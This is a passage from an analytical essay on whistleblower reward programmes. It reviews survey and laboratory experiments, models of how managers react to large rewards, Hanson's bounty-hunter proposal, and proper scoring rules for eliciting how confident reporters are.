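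The answers also contained information about absence that didn't require anyone to accuse a colleague. When a colleague had missed every audit visit, employees who were offered no reward and whose answers would stay with the researchers were only 1.4 percentage points more likely to report that colleague absent, but 12.8 points less likely to confirm that the colleague had been at work. Some of them may not have known a person who was hardly ever there. Still, a ministry could learn a lot by asking employees whom they can vouch for, and this would be easier on them than asking for accusations.

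Employees could also say they didn't know, as they did in nearly a fifth of answers, so those who reported an absence were probably fairly sure of it. They may have been less sure that it was misconduct, since the teacher could have been ill.

### Frauds too small to earn a reward

In *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, Berger, Perreault and Wainberg (2017) tested how a reward minimum like the SEC's affects the reporting of smaller frauds. They gave 166 graduate accounting students a story in which somebody discovers a fraud, and asked how likely that person was to report it. The students thought the person was more likely to report the fraud if that person qualified for a reward. If a reward existed but the fraud was too small to qualify, the students thought the person was less likely to report it promptly than if there were no reward. According to Hellegaard's (2017) account from Wainberg's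 university, *Financial Awards Can Actually Discourage Whistleblowers*, the students also thought the person was more likely to wait for the fraud to grow.

Sawada (2023), in *通報者報奨金プログラムにおける閾値の設定が通報行動に与える影響*, repeated the experiment with 300 people in Japan and analysed the 266 who had understood the story. Their average age was 46, about twice that of the original participants. In the story, an accounts clerk at a uniform maker finds invoices for cheap Central American cloth, although the company's contract with a US government agency requires North American cloth. The fraud has brought in $50,000 a month for 16 months, a total of $800,000. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 8, how likely the clerk was to report now and how likely the clerk was to wait.

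| Reward scheme in the story | Report now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of any fraud of at least $700,000 | 5.27 | 4.24 |
| None | 4.63 | 4.74 |
| 30% of any fraud of at least $900,000 | 3.70 | 5.35 |

Berger and colleagues see this as crowding out, but the amounts in Sawada's version allow a simpler explanation. The clerk will qualify for $270,000 in two months, when the fraud reaches $900,000. A clerk who cares about the fraud as much as ever might still wait for that. An experiment with a fraud that had stopped growing could distinguish the two explanations, and Sawada suggests trying a story in which the amount has a limit.

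The wording may also have contributed. In the story as Sawada prints it, only the versions with a reward scheme include a warning that most people who report suffer severe retaliation. If participants who read the other versions never saw that warning, the difference could explain part of the gap between 4.63 and 3.70, and the table would understate how much the available reward helped.

The invoices make the fraud obvious, so these participants were predicting what a clerk who was certain of it would do. An uncertain clerk would also have the battery engineer's reason to wait.

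### Real money in the laboratory

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020, *Motivating Whistleblowers*) had 471 people in California play a game in which employees could report a manager for breaking the law. Each firm had a manager and two employees, who first solved puzzles together to build some loyalty. The manager could then break the law, which doubled the money the firm shared out but took 2 units (worth $1) from each of six players who represented the public. Employees said in advance whether they would report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee 5 units and the manager 14. In half of the conditions, an employee who reported also received a reward of 10 units.

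Butler and colleagues also varied between sessions whether the public knew that the manager's crime cost them money, and whether the public could send a smiling, neutral or frowning face to an employee who reported.

| Employees willing to report | No reward | Reward of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm hidden, no faces | 19% | 59% |
| Harm hidden, faces | 9% | 40% |
| Harm known, no faces | 23% | 21% |
| Harm known, faces | 18% | 57% |

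The reward greatly increased reporting in three of the four settings. Butler and colleagues had expected the reward to work against public approval. When the public knew about the harm, the chance of receiving a face raised reporting from 21% to 57% among employees offered a reward, and made no clear difference among those not offered one. This is the reverse of what the reputation theory of crowding out predicts. Perhaps the public's approval made it easier to take the money.

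The exception is the third row, where five of 22 employees would report without a reward and five of 24 with one. Butler and colleagues suggest that knowing about the harm strengthened the moral motive to report and that the reward then displaced it, but they didn't design the experiment to test this. Each percentage in the table comes from only 20 to 34 people, so one odd row is weak evidence either way. Managers also broke the law less often when employees could earn a reward, but only about 8% of the 103 managers broke it, and the difference wasn't significant.

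Employees in this game couldn't report an innocent manager, because they answered for the case in which the manager had broken the law. Every report led to a fine.

Stikeleather (2013), in *The Economic and Behavioral Effects of Offering Financial Rewards for Internal Whistle-Blowing*, studied rewards paid by employers. Participants playing employers offered wages to participants playing workers. Theft then sometimes reduced an employer's earnings. Only the worker saw the theft, and the employer recovered the loss if the worker reported it. Some employers could promise a reward for reporting, while others could only pay a higher wage and hope for goodwill in return.

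Workers who were promised a reward reported theft more than twice as often as workers whose employers couldn't offer one. The two groups of employers spent about the same on wages and expected rewards combined, so those who offered rewards were better off. But rewards also changed why people reported. Workers with higher wages, and workers who thought reporting was morally right, reported more often only where rewards were impossible. No worker reported when the employer could have offered a reward but didn't.

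That last result is somewhat uncertain, because most employers who could offer a reward did, which left few workers without one. It is still consistent with crowding out, if the reward replaced the moral motive but was a stronger incentive, so that reporting rose. Stikeleather warns employers that rewards may make workers less willing to help in other ways. The workers in his experiment were also anonymous and safe from retaliation, so they had very little to lose by reporting, and a modest reward could easily outweigh that.

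### Rewards compared with duties, fines and protection

Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The incentives matrix*, ran survey experiments on the reporting of illegal behaviour with a representative panel of over 2,000 employees. They compared four legal tools: rewards, protection for those who report, a duty to report, and liability for those who don't. They found that in some cases offering a reward would lead to less reporting. They also found a "holier-than-thou effect", in which people expect themselves to behave better than others. This complicates any survey on the subject, because someone who expects to report out of principle may also say that money wouldn't matter.

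Whether rewards or penalties work better seems to depend on what other people do. In *The effect of incentive framing and descriptive norms*, a laboratory experiment by Chen, Nichol and Zhou (2017), penalties raised internal reporting more than rewards did when the norm of reporting was stronger. A company where most people already speak up might therefore do better with an enforced duty to report. Schmolke and Utikal also found that a fine of 10 points brought in more reports than a reward of 10, although they didn't vary the norm.

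Combining a reward with a penalty may add little. *Examining Incentive Contracts for Whistleblowing Intentions* (Barros, 2024) reports an experiment in which the combination didn't raise people's intention to report significantly above either incentive alone. In the arithmetic, the two effects should add up, because R and L both lower the break-even confidence. The most likely reason they didn't is that a second incentive can't move someone who has already decided to report.

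Protection can have side effects. Wilson, in *The Effect of the Dodd-Frank Act on Corporate Whistleblowing*, found that neither stronger protection nor a reward had an overall effect on people's intention to report. Stronger protection made the drawbacks of reporting seem greater, perhaps because it reminded people of what they needed protection from. The reward made both the drawbacks and the benefits seem smaller. In the laboratory experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier, 2023), a manager could embezzle money while an employee watched, and the two then played a game that depended on trust. The results suggest that protecting the employee could deter embezzlement but also damage cooperation between them.

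People also care about what happens to the wrongdoer. In *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), hardly anyone reported misconduct when the punishment was mild. When it was severe and certain, people were willing to report and misconduct dropped substantially. Similarly, Fiorin's unpaid employees reported more often to a ministry that might act.

### Why the results disagree

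Reviews of this research tend to favour rewards. Barros reviewed 35 papers from 2006 to 2023 and found that most results on monetary incentives were positive and significant. *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) calls the evidence "rather encouraging". Counting positive results can mislead, though, if journals prefer to publish them, and many results from laboratory games don't cancel out a contrary result from an experiment with real colleagues.

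| Study | Type of answer | Whom a report hurts | Effect of a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiorin, names might reach the ministry | Real choice | A real colleague | Fell by a third |
| Fiorin, names stay with researchers | Real choice | Nobody | Nearly doubled |
| Butler and colleagues | Real choice, made in advance | Another player | Rose in three settings of four |
| Stikeleather | Real choice | Apparently nobody | More than doubled |
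| Schmolke and Utikal | Real choice | Another player | Rose |
| Berger and colleagues, Sawada | Prediction about someone else | The employer | Rose if payable, fell if not |

Whether a study measures what people say or what they do doesn't explain why the results disagree. Rewards reduced reporting in Fiorin's real choices and in some imagined ones, and increased it in other studies of both kinds. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) sorts the methods into imagined scenarios, memories of past cases, staged situations and economic games, and each has its own weaknesses. Scenario studies, for example, may get the overall level of reporting wrong. To avoid this problem, Sawada asked about the clerk, because earlier research had found that people overrate their own ethics but predict other people's behaviour quite well.

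The dollar amount of a reward explains little, and its size relative to what else the reporter gains and loses matters much more. A reward of 50 euro cents more than doubled reporting in Schmolke and Utikal's experiment, while Fiorin's $1.30, worth two hours' work to the people he paid, backfired. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the cost of reporting at a few cents or dollars and then offers a reward that exceeds it. In a small Afghan community, reporters also faced angry neighbours, and nobody knows how much money would have offset that.

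Fiorin argues that his reward can't have been too small, because the same amount worked when reports were harmless. This shows that the amount was enough to interest people, but a larger one might still have worked when reports did harm. Suppose a teacher values action against absence at 300 afghanis and avoiding trouble with colleagues at 250. The teacher reports without being paid. If taking money also brings shame that the teacher values avoiding at 200, an offer of 100 makes reporting worth −50 and the teacher stays silent. An offer of 300 makes it worth 150, and the teacher reports. Fiorin tested only one amount, so his results are consistent with both this teacher and one who would refuse any amount.

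The seriousness of the wrong may also matter, since a worse wrong gives people a stronger moral motive to report, which a payment could displace. The third row of Butler and colleagues' results suggests this, but they varied whether the public knew about the harm, not how serious it was. Teacher absence and an $800,000 fraud differ in seriousness but also in almost everything else, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. An experiment that offered the same reward for reporting a small and a large theft would be simple to run and would test the effect more directly.

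Harm to a known colleague is the best-supported cause, because Fiorin changed whether reports could do harm and kept everything else the same. This explanation also fits the laboratory results. Butler's managers lost $7 to someone they had met while doing puzzles, and the theft in Stikeleather's game seems to have been part of the rules, so there was no thief to punish. Barros found that closeness to the wrongdoer significantly affected people's intention to report. The size of the harm seems to matter less than whether there is any, since Fiorin's reward backfired about as much when the example was a small pay cut as when it was dismissal.

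Some deterrents to reporting may be hard to offset with money. In *Rewards and Fear of Being Labeled As Racist*, Dhaliwal, Farrar and Hausserman let people name the cash reward they would need to report a tax fraud, but intentions to report still didn't rise significantly when the reporter and the wrongdoer were of different races.

This makes the wheelchair clerk an awkward case. The reward of $100,000 is large, but the salesman works down the corridor.

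### Reporters who aren't sure

Nearly everyone in these experiments was certain or close to it, so we can learn little from them about reporting a 10% suspicion. A few researchers have studied weaker evidence. Kelly, Lennard and Tian used a scenario in which an employee is uncertain whether misconduct occurred and how much harm it did. They compared cash with *prosocial rewards*, which benefit someone other than the reporter. Prosocial rewards made people more likely to report than no reward did, and motivated them at least as much as cash.

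This result is compatible with the idea that people feel ashamed to profit from an accusation, and that a reward that goes to someone else avoids this problem. But Kelly and colleagues found only weak evidence that prosocial rewards worked by making reporting seem more moral, and failing to find a difference from cash doesn't show that the two work equally well. A 2022 conference abstract, *Using Prosocial Rewards and Cash Rewards in Whistleblower Programs*, reports that neither type of reward made people think misconduct less likely. When participants imagined themselves as the wrongdoer, only cash made them think others would be more likely to report them. A company that wants to make wrongdoers fear being reported may therefore prefer cash, even if a donation brings in as many reports.

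Another scenario experiment varied the strength of the evidence and whether the company offered its own reward for internal reports. In every condition, people were more likely to report to the company than to the SEC. They were most inclined to go to the SEC when the evidence was strong and the company offered a reward, but when the evidence was weak, the company's reward made them less inclined to do so. An internal reward might therefore help keep weak suspicions inside the company, where a discreet first check is cheapest, though it is odd that the same reward would send strong ones outside.

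*Reporting Fraud* (Brink, Eller and Gan, 2015) studied the *bystander effect*, in which people are less likely to act if others could act instead. People felt less responsible for reporting a questionable act when they knew others were aware of it, but there was no bystander effect when the evidence was weak. Perhaps people with weak evidence were so unlikely to report that the presence of others made little difference. Even when several employees have strong evidence, an authority can't count on getting a report, because each may leave it to the others.

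"Strong" and "weak" evidence aren't probabilities, so none of this shows where people's thresholds lie or how far a reward moves them. A small change to the laboratory games could show both. Suppose an employee pays 5 units to report, as in Butler's game, but knows only the probability that the manager broke the law and receives the reward only if the report is right. Some employees have no moral motive, while others value exposing a guilty manager at 10 units, and a reward may or may not destroy that motive.

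| Reward | Threshold with no moral motive | Threshold with a motive worth 10 | Threshold if any reward destroys the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never reports | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 50 | 10% | 8% | 10% |

With a reward of 10, only the employee whose motive survived would report a 35% suspicion, which would distinguish that employee from the other two types. A reward of 50 would be much less informative, because all the thresholds would be between 8% and 10%.

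The game would also need an innocent manager who loses money when an employee wrongly accuses them. If guilt about a false accusation feels as bad as losing 5 units, it acts as a penalty F of 5. An employee with no other moral motive would then need to be 67% confident, instead of 50%, to report for a reward of 10.

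## How large rewards change the behaviour of managers and colleagues

In most of those experiments, the people who might be accused could do little about the reward. Real managers know about the reward, and they decide what their staff see, whom the company hires and whether to pay someone to keep quiet. A low confidence threshold makes these reactions more likely because it requires a large reward. The sales manager at the wheelchair firm would lose $60,000 by reporting, so an authority has to offer $600,000 for a 10% threshold.

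### What managers tell their staff

Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng modelled how managers might react to large rewards. Zheng's business school, McCombs, explains their paper in *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*. In their model, a manager discovers a defect, such as a safety flaw, and decides whether to tell a worker, who could then fix it or report it to a regulator for a reward. If the reward is moderate, the manager tells the worker, who usually fixes the defect. If the reward is very large, the worker would rather report the defect than fix it, so the manager says nothing and the defect is neither reported nor fixed.

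For example, suppose a battery manufacturer gains $1 million if an engineer fixes a defect and loses $3 million if the engineer reports it, compared with what happens if the engineer keeps quiet. The manager doesn't know which engineers would report a defect, but knows that more of them would do so for a larger reward.

| Reward | Engineers who would report if told | Company's average gain from telling them | Defects fixed, out of 100 | Defects reported, out of 100 |
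|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5% | $800,000 | 95 | 5 |
| $500,000 | 20% | $200,000 | 80 | 20 |
| $1 million | 40% | −$600,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the model, managers stop sharing information once more than a quarter of engineers would report. Real companies differ in how much they have at stake and can't hide everything, so reporting would fall more gradually.

The model hasn't been tested on real companies. Zheng's example is Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, tightly controlled who knew about its faulty devices. Although the case shows how secrecy hides a problem, it isn't evidence that rewards cause secrecy, because Holmes had many other reasons to be secretive.

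Secrecy also limits how confident an unsure person can become. The wheelchair clerk became 10% confident that a salesman was crooked after seeing Sunday delivery dates and matching signatures, which together were eleven times as common among crooked salesmen as among honest ones. Suppose the authority doubles the reward to $200,000, which lowers the clerk's threshold to 5%, and the firm responds by hiding delivery dates from the clerk. If matching signatures alone are three times as common among crooked salesmen, the clerk is only 3% confident and doesn't report.

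A large reward can also lead a manager to make the firm's evidence less accurate. Nan's *Whistleblowing and Information System Design* models a manager who chooses how accurate the firm's early-warning system is. The manager would choose a perfect system if there were no whistleblowing, but a large enough reward leads the manager to bias it, towards pessimism if defects seem unlikely and towards optimism if they seem likely. The pessimistic bias makes sense if false alarms keep employees' confidence below the level at which they would report. Suppose 5 products in 100 are defective, and the system flags all five and 45 sound ones. An employee who sees a warning is then 10% confident that the product is defective, instead of certain, and may investigate it without wanting to report it.

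*Leaks, disclosures and internal communication* (Banerjee, Hu and Kim, 2024) reaches a less pessimistic result. In the paper's model, a manager can divert the company's cash and mislead an employee, who may leak what the manager said. Stronger incentives to leak reduce the diversion and make the share price more informative, but they also make the manager distort internal messages more. The company loses value overall only if it depends heavily on employees acting on accurate information. Requiring better public disclosure avoids this trade-off because it reduces both the diversion and the distortion.

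### Telling the company first

Critics of rewards, including the British regulators, have also worried that employees will report suspicions to the authority rather than to their employer, who could often stop the problem sooner. Iwasaki (2018) argues in *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting* that a reward can, up to a point, encourage employees to report to their employer.

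In his model, an employee foresees a crime and can tell an honest compliance office, which takes measures that make the crime less profitable. The company then decides whether to go ahead. If it does, the employee can report it to a regulator, collect a reward and have the company fined. The employee cares about the harm the crime does, which reporting it afterwards doesn't undo.

Suppose the crime would earn the company $1 million, or $700,000 if someone has warned the compliance office, and the fine is $800,000. Reporting internally costs the employee $10,000, and reporting to the regulator costs $50,000. The employee considers the harm as bad as losing $60,000.

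- With a reward below $50,000, the employee would never go to the regulator. The company commits the crime whether or not anyone warns the compliance office, so the employee doesn't bother.
- Between $50,000 and $100,000, the company knows that the employee will go to the regulator. An internal report now makes the crime unprofitable and prevents it, and this is worth more to the employee than the reward.
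- Above $100,000, the employee waits for the crime and collects. The company pays the fine and still makes $200,000.

Employees and companies differ, so in Iwasaki's model the chance of an internal report rises gradually with the reward and then falls to zero. He concludes that the best reward balances the crimes prevented by internal reports against the crimes deterred by the threat of outside reports.

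Most people who report outside their company seem to tell the company first. A Pfizer employee reported internally that the company was marketing its drug Bextra for uses that US regulators had declined to approve. Pfizer carried on, so he sued under the False Claims Act. The company settled for $2.3 billion, and he received about $51.5 million. In the study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers that Beri and Baker cite, 18 of the 22 who worked for the company they sued had reported internally first. According to the National Whistleblowers Center, which campaigns for whistleblowers, 96 of 107 employees who filed False Claims Act suits between 2007 and 2010 had also done so. About 83% of employees who received SEC awards had either reported internally first or understood that their superiors already knew.

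These figures count against the idea that rewards routinely make employees skip internal reporting. But they don't show how many would have reported internally without a reward, and critics need that comparison to make their case.

### Asking people what would tempt them

Iwasaki (2025), in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, tried to measure this with an online survey of 474 people in the United States, 315 of whom passed checks that they had understood it. Respondents imagined being an assistant manager at a car maker who discovers that new cars lack a legally required device for reducing harmful emissions, and that a supervisor has ignored the problem. The assistant manager could tell the compliance department at once, but would need about four weeks to gather enough evidence for the regulator, while the cars kept polluting.

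Without any reward, 83% said they would probably report internally, and 75% said they would probably report to the regulator. Iwasaki then asked how large a reward would make them willing to go to the regulator, and how large a reward would stop them from reporting internally first if they would lose the reward if the company fixed the problem. The table shows the answers of the people whose behaviour each reward could change.

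| Reward | Unwilling to go to the regulator without a reward (78 people): would now go | Would have reported internally first (260 people): would no longer do so |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 28% | 17% |
| Under $100,000 | 56% | 25% |
| Under $200,000 | 73% | 29% |
| Under $1 million | 87% | 33% |
| Under $2 million | 91% | 34% |

About two thirds of the 260 said they would always report internally first. Iwasaki also measured how much weight people gave to others' welfare by asking them to divide money between themselves and someone else. He classed 69% of the sample as prosocial, and 61% of that group said they would always report internally first, compared with 45% of the rest.

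He concludes that the common criticism is unjustified because it treats the company and the regulator as interchangeable. He argues that the regulator demands more proof, and that people who care about the harm won't let it grow while they collect evidence. A reward may also make compliance departments take internal reports more seriously, because they know the employee will go to the regulator next if they ignore the report. The survey may overstate the damage because it couldn't measure that effect, and probably also because it assumed that a successful internal report always forfeits the reward. If an employee goes to the SEC within 120 days of telling the company, the SEC treats the report as made on the day the employee told the company.

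"Unjustified" still seems too strong. A $200,000 reward would stop more than a quarter of the people willing to report internally from going to the company first, and Iwasaki recommends measures to limit this effect. He also paid people 60 cents for quick answers about an imagined case, and he notes that a very large reward might tempt even those who said they would always report internally.

The table also suggests that smaller rewards can do harm. Half of the people who would be put off by some reward of up to $2 million would be put off by less than $50,000. Raising the reward above $200,000 changes few answers of either kind. If real employees behave like this, the modest rewards that Iwasaki favours have most of the benefits of large ones and most of this harm.

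### Paying for silence

A reward must also stay well below the sanction, or people can profit by staging a violation. Suppose the owner of a small wheelchair firm bills for $104,000 of invented orders and has to pay back three times that, $312,000, when someone reports it. If the reward were $400,000, the owner could arrange for the temp to report the fraud, and together they would make $191,000 after the temp's $1,000 cost. They would lose money only if the reward were below about $209,000 (the sanction minus what the fraud brought in, plus the temp's cost). US programmes avoid this problem because they pay at most 30% of what they collect.

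A reward below the sanction creates the opposite problem, since the wrongdoer can pay more for silence than the authority pays for a report. If the clerk has proof of the fraud and the reward is $62,400, the clerk gains $52,400 from reporting, after costs, and the firm loses $312,000. Any payment between those amounts leaves both better off than a report would. A clerk who also values exposing the fraud at $30,000 would want at least $82,400, so people with strong moral motives are harder to bribe. Offering hush money is risky for the firm, though, because a large offer would make a clerk who was 10% confident of the fraud nearly certain of it.

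Companies may also buy silence less openly, through stock options. A study described by Human Resources Online found that firms granted staff more stock options in years when they were breaking the rules, and that firms that granted more were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. The researchers concluded that the firms did this on purpose. Options lose value when a scandal lowers the share price, so they would give employees a reason to keep quiet even if nobody mentioned it. Another possible explanation is that fast-growing companies both grant more options and break more rules.

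Robin Hanson's *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* describes a system that relies almost entirely on rewards. Everyone must carry insurance for at least a few million dollars of legal liability. Courts punish nearly all crimes with fines, which the insurers pay, and private *bounty hunters* collect a bounty when they prove a crime in court. Insurers would have a reason to monitor their clients, and police officers couldn't protect one another by staying silent, because anyone could earn a bounty by exposing them.

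Hanson argues in *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* that the fine for a crime should be much larger than the bounty. The fine should cover all the harm from the crime, including what bounty hunters spend on catching people, which competition pushes up to about the size of the bounty. If the fine were only slightly larger than the bounty, most of the harm would come from the hunting, and it might be better to legalise the act.

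A large gap between the fine and the bounty lets hunters and insurers both gain by suppressing evidence. If the fine is $300,000 and the bounty $100,000, an insurer who pays a hunter $200,000 to suppress the evidence saves $100,000, and the hunter earns twice the bounty. Hanson expects hunters to get much less than the full fine, because such deals are hard to make. Another hunter may find the same evidence, the first may be bluffing or secretly recording the conversation, and nothing stops a blackmailer from demanding more money later. Where the gap has to be large, for example when the fine is more than three times the bounty, he would ban these deals and most contact between hunters and insurers.

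The ban has a drawback. A hunter who saw a crime coming could no longer sell the insurer a warning, and might wait for the crime and then collect the reward. Hanson accepts this, since insurers watch their clients anyway. He is less worried about amateurs who stumble on evidence, as the clerk did, because they spend little on finding it. That makes sense if the aim is only to make crime expensive, but a firm that has bought the clerk's silence can go on billing for invented patients.

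Others have proposed such bounties to enforce a ban on developing more advanced AI, with the whole fine going to whoever reports the developer. The main objection is that developers could get a friend to report them and hand back the money. Paying out only part of the fine would prevent this, but developers could then once again save money by paying potential reporters more than the reward, but less than the fine, to stay silent. Insurers might also charge more to anyone who bought a lot of AI chips, though most of these buyers would be doing nothing wrong.

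### Whom employers hire

Employers may also avoid hiring people who seem likely to report them. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot and Mungan, 2024) models an employer who plans to break the law and hires a worker only if the profit the worker brings in exceeds the sanction multiplied by the chance that the worker reports. Suppose a worker would add $200,000 in profit and the sanction is $1 million. If the reward leads 15% of workers to report, the expected loss is $150,000 and the employer hires the worker. If a larger reward leads 30% to report, the expected loss is $300,000 and the employer turns down a productive worker.

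De Mot and Mungan admit that direct evidence that managers avoid hiring potential whistleblowers is hard to find, because managers have good reason to hide the practice. Their indirect evidence is that former whistleblowers have trouble finding work, but employers can identify past whistleblowers much more easily than they can predict future ones. De Mot and Mungan also assume that an employer can commit the crime with no staff. Someone has to process the invoices, so a crooked firm would more likely hire someone loyal, such as a relative of the owner, than hire nobody.

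Howse and Daniels suggested in 1995 that rewards might lead managers to steer junior staff towards skills that only one firm or industry needs, so that the staff would have more to lose by reporting. They also expected rewards to damage trust between colleagues. Friebel and Guriev argue that junior managers are more likely to learn of inflated earnings when their own divisions do badly. A reward for exposing the inflated earnings, or a bribe for keeping quiet, therefore partly pays them for poor results.

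### Why lowering the cost does less damage

If there is no penalty for wrong reports, halving the clerk's $10,000 cost of reporting lowers the confidence threshold as much as doubling a $50,000 reward, but it tempts the clerk less to go to the authority. A clerk who has proof gains $90,000 from an outside report with the doubled reward, but $45,000 with the halved cost. If stopping the fraud quietly inside the company is worth $60,000 to the clerk, the clerk will go to the authority instead only with the doubled reward.

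Unlike a reward for outside reports, protection can also cover internal reports. Iwasaki recommends that companies protect internal reporting through investigations that employees trust, strict rules against retaliation and real anonymity. He bases this on a survey in which the main reasons for not reporting internally were doubt that anything would be done (59%), fear of retaliation (46%) and fear of losing anonymity (39%).

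Lowering the cost of reporting can still lead managers to hide defects, because they react to the chance of being reported. If anonymity made 40% of the battery engineers willing to report, their manager would hide defects just as with a $1 million reward. A lower cost also reduces the payment needed to keep someone silent. The clerk with proof would accept anything above $45,000 instead of $90,000, so an authority that relies on protecting people who report has more need to punish hush payments.

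A reward alone may not safely persuade people with a lot to lose to report low-confidence suspicions. The sales manager needs $600,000 to report a 10% suspicion, but for the $104,000 fraud, any reward above about $209,000 would make it profitable to stage a fraud and collect the reward. Protection would have to cut the sales manager's cost of reporting from $60,000 to about $21,000 before a reward within that limit would be enough.

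## Stated confidence and combined weak suspicions

With a plain reward and a 10% threshold, the authority can't tell an 11% suspicion from a 90% one, which is a problem when it is short of staff. In the earlier example, it had 150 reports at 15% confidence, 50 at 60% and time for only 100 investigations. It gained about $8.1 million by picking reports at random. If it knew each reporter's confidence, it could investigate the strongest reports first and gain $13.75 million.

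Reporters will state their confidence honestly only if the payment depends on the number they give, so that they expect to earn the most by giving the true one. Adding a question to the form isn't enough, because a plain reward pays the same whatever the number, and someone who wants the salesman investigated has a reason to write 90%.

Let r be the confidence the reporter states and S a sum of money that sets the scale of the payments. Under the *quadratic rule*, the reporter receives S(2r − r²) if the suspicion proves right and pays Sr² if it proves wrong. Someone whose real confidence is p then expects

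pS(2r − r²) − (1 − p)Sr² = S(2pr − r²) = S(p² − (r − p)²)

The last version shows that the reporter loses S times the square of the gap between r and p, so the best answer is r = p, which earns Sp² on average. Statisticians call a rule with this property a *proper scoring rule* and use such rules to grade weather forecasts and, more recently, the stated confidence of language models.

Reporting still costs C, so it pays only if Sp² is greater than C, or

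p > √(C/S)

A 10% threshold therefore requires S = 100C, whereas a plain reward of 10C gives the same threshold. The temp at the wheelchair firm has a reporting cost of $1,000, so S is $100,000. At 10% confidence, the temp gains $19,000 if right and loses $1,000 if wrong. The average gain is $1,000, which equals the cost of reporting.

| Temp's confidence | Receives if right | Pays if wrong | Average gain after costs | Average gain with a plain $10,000 reward |
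|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $9,750 | $250 | −$750 | −$500 |
| 10% | $19,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 20% | $36,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| 50% | $75,000 | $25,000 | $24,000 | $4,000 |
| 90% | $99,000 | $81,000 | $80,000 | $8,000 |

### A hundred small bets

The quadratic rule amounts to offering the reporter many simple bets at once. Suppose the authority sells the temp up to 100 tickets, each of which pays $2,000 if the suspicion proves right. The first ticket costs $10, and each one after that costs $20 more than the last, up to $1,990. To someone who is 10% confident, a ticket is worth $200 on average, so the temp buys the ten that cost less than that and spends $1,000. If the suspicion is right, the tickets pay $20,000 and the temp gains $19,000 overall, but if it is wrong, the temp loses the $1,000. These are the quadratic rule's payments, and the number of tickets bought shows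 how confident the temp is.

Each ticket has its own break-even confidence, from 0.5% to 99.5%. Schervish (1989) showed in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* that proper scoring rules in general can be built this way and differ only in how much they stake on each threshold. Levinstein (2017) works through the result in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*. Equal stakes on every threshold give the quadratic rule, stakes concentrated near 0% and 100% give the logarithmic rule, and stakes concentrated around 50% give the spherical rule. If all the money is staked on a single threshold, the rule is only weakly proper. Lying never raises the expected reward, but every answer on the same side of the threshold as the person's true confidence earns the same amount, which is the weakness of the plain reward.

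An authority can therefore base payments only on the distinctions it needs. In the example, it needs to separate the 15% suspicions from the 60% ones, which a form with two boxes would do. Ticking "possible" pays $10,000 if the report is right and costs nothing if it is wrong. Ticking "probable" pays $12,000 if right and costs $2,000 if wrong. Both are worth $5,000 on average to someone who is 50% sure, so people who are more than 50% sure tick "probable" and people who are less sure tick "possible".

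The two boxes also cost much less than the quadratic rule. If reporting costs everyone $1,000 and the authority investigates all 200 reports, it pays on average a total of $525,000 in plain rewards, $545,000 with the two boxes and $2.14 million under the quadratic rule. If reporting costs everyone the clerk's $10,000, the quadratic rule costs $21.4 million, more than the $16.25 million the reports are worth.

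### Where the arithmetic fails

The quadratic rule relies on large penalties, and the temp has only $3,000 in the bank. The temp can't lose more than that, so stating a confidence above about 17% doesn't increase the possible loss. A temp whose real confidence is about 4% or more therefore does best by claiming certainty. The two boxes avoid this problem because the temp can afford to lose $2,000, which the authority could even collect in advance as a deposit. Adding a flat payment to the quadratic rule so that nobody loses money would be worse, because people could then collect it for a report with no evidence.

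Cautious people understate their confidence, because a lower number narrows the gap between the two possible outcomes. For example, if someone's utility is the square root of their wealth, and they are 50% sure and have $80,000 left after paying the cost of reporting, they do best under the temp's quadratic rule by stating 40%.

Small stakes cause a different problem. If an online form takes $50 worth of time, a 10% threshold requires an S of only $5,000, and someone who is 10% confident but states 20% loses only $50 on average. Other motives can easily outweigh that. Suppose the reporter values exposing a real fraud at $4,000 and the chance that the authority acts equals the stated confidence. The reporter then does best by stating 1.4 times their true confidence, so 10% becomes 14% and 50% becomes 70%. With S at $100,000, they would do best by stating only 1.02 times their true confidence.

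The hardest problem is that many suspicions are never resolved. Levinstein's account assumes that neither people's beliefs nor their actions affect whether what they bet on is true. The confidence stated in a report doesn't affect whether the salesman is a crook, but it may determine whether anyone finds out. If the authority investigates only reports of 30% or more and neither pays nor charges for the rest, anyone whose actual confidence is between about 17% and 30% gains by stating 30%.

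The authority can restore the incentive to report honestly by investigating a random tenth of the weaker reports and multiplying the payments for that tenth by ten. But a temp who truthfully stated 25% would then risk a penalty of $62,500.

Even an investigation may reach the wrong verdict. If the authority confirms only 30% of true suspicions and counts the others as wrong, a reporter who is 50% sure earns the most by stating 15%, because the rule pays for predicting the investigator's verdict. The authority could correct for this if it knew what reporters believed about its success rate.

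For these reasons the full quadratic rule seems unsuited to most reporting offices. It might work for a bank that files thousands of reports, can pay the rule's penalties and cares little about any single report. A form for clerks should probably have no more than two boxes.

### Two weak reports

A stated confidence is also useful because the authority can combine it with others. Suppose the clerk reports the salesman with 10% confidence. A receptionist at the doctor's surgery, who has never spoken to the clerk, notices that the doctor was on holiday when several of the orders were signed. She is also 10% confident.

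The clerk's evidence and the receptionist's each multiply the odds by 11. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, the two together give 121 to 99, or a probability of 55%. The authority only breaks even on a report at 10%, but a case at 55% is worth $225,000 to it. Two reports at 5%, neither worth investigating alone, combine to about 22% and are worth about $58,000.

The gain disappears if both people rely on the same evidence. If the receptionist became suspicious only because the clerk rang to ask about the signatures, the probability is still 10%. It would be 25% if the receptionist had also noticed something that tripled the odds by itself. People who have never spoken can also make the same mistake. For example, the surgery might let a locum sign with the doctor's stamp, which would explain both the matching signatures and the holiday dates.

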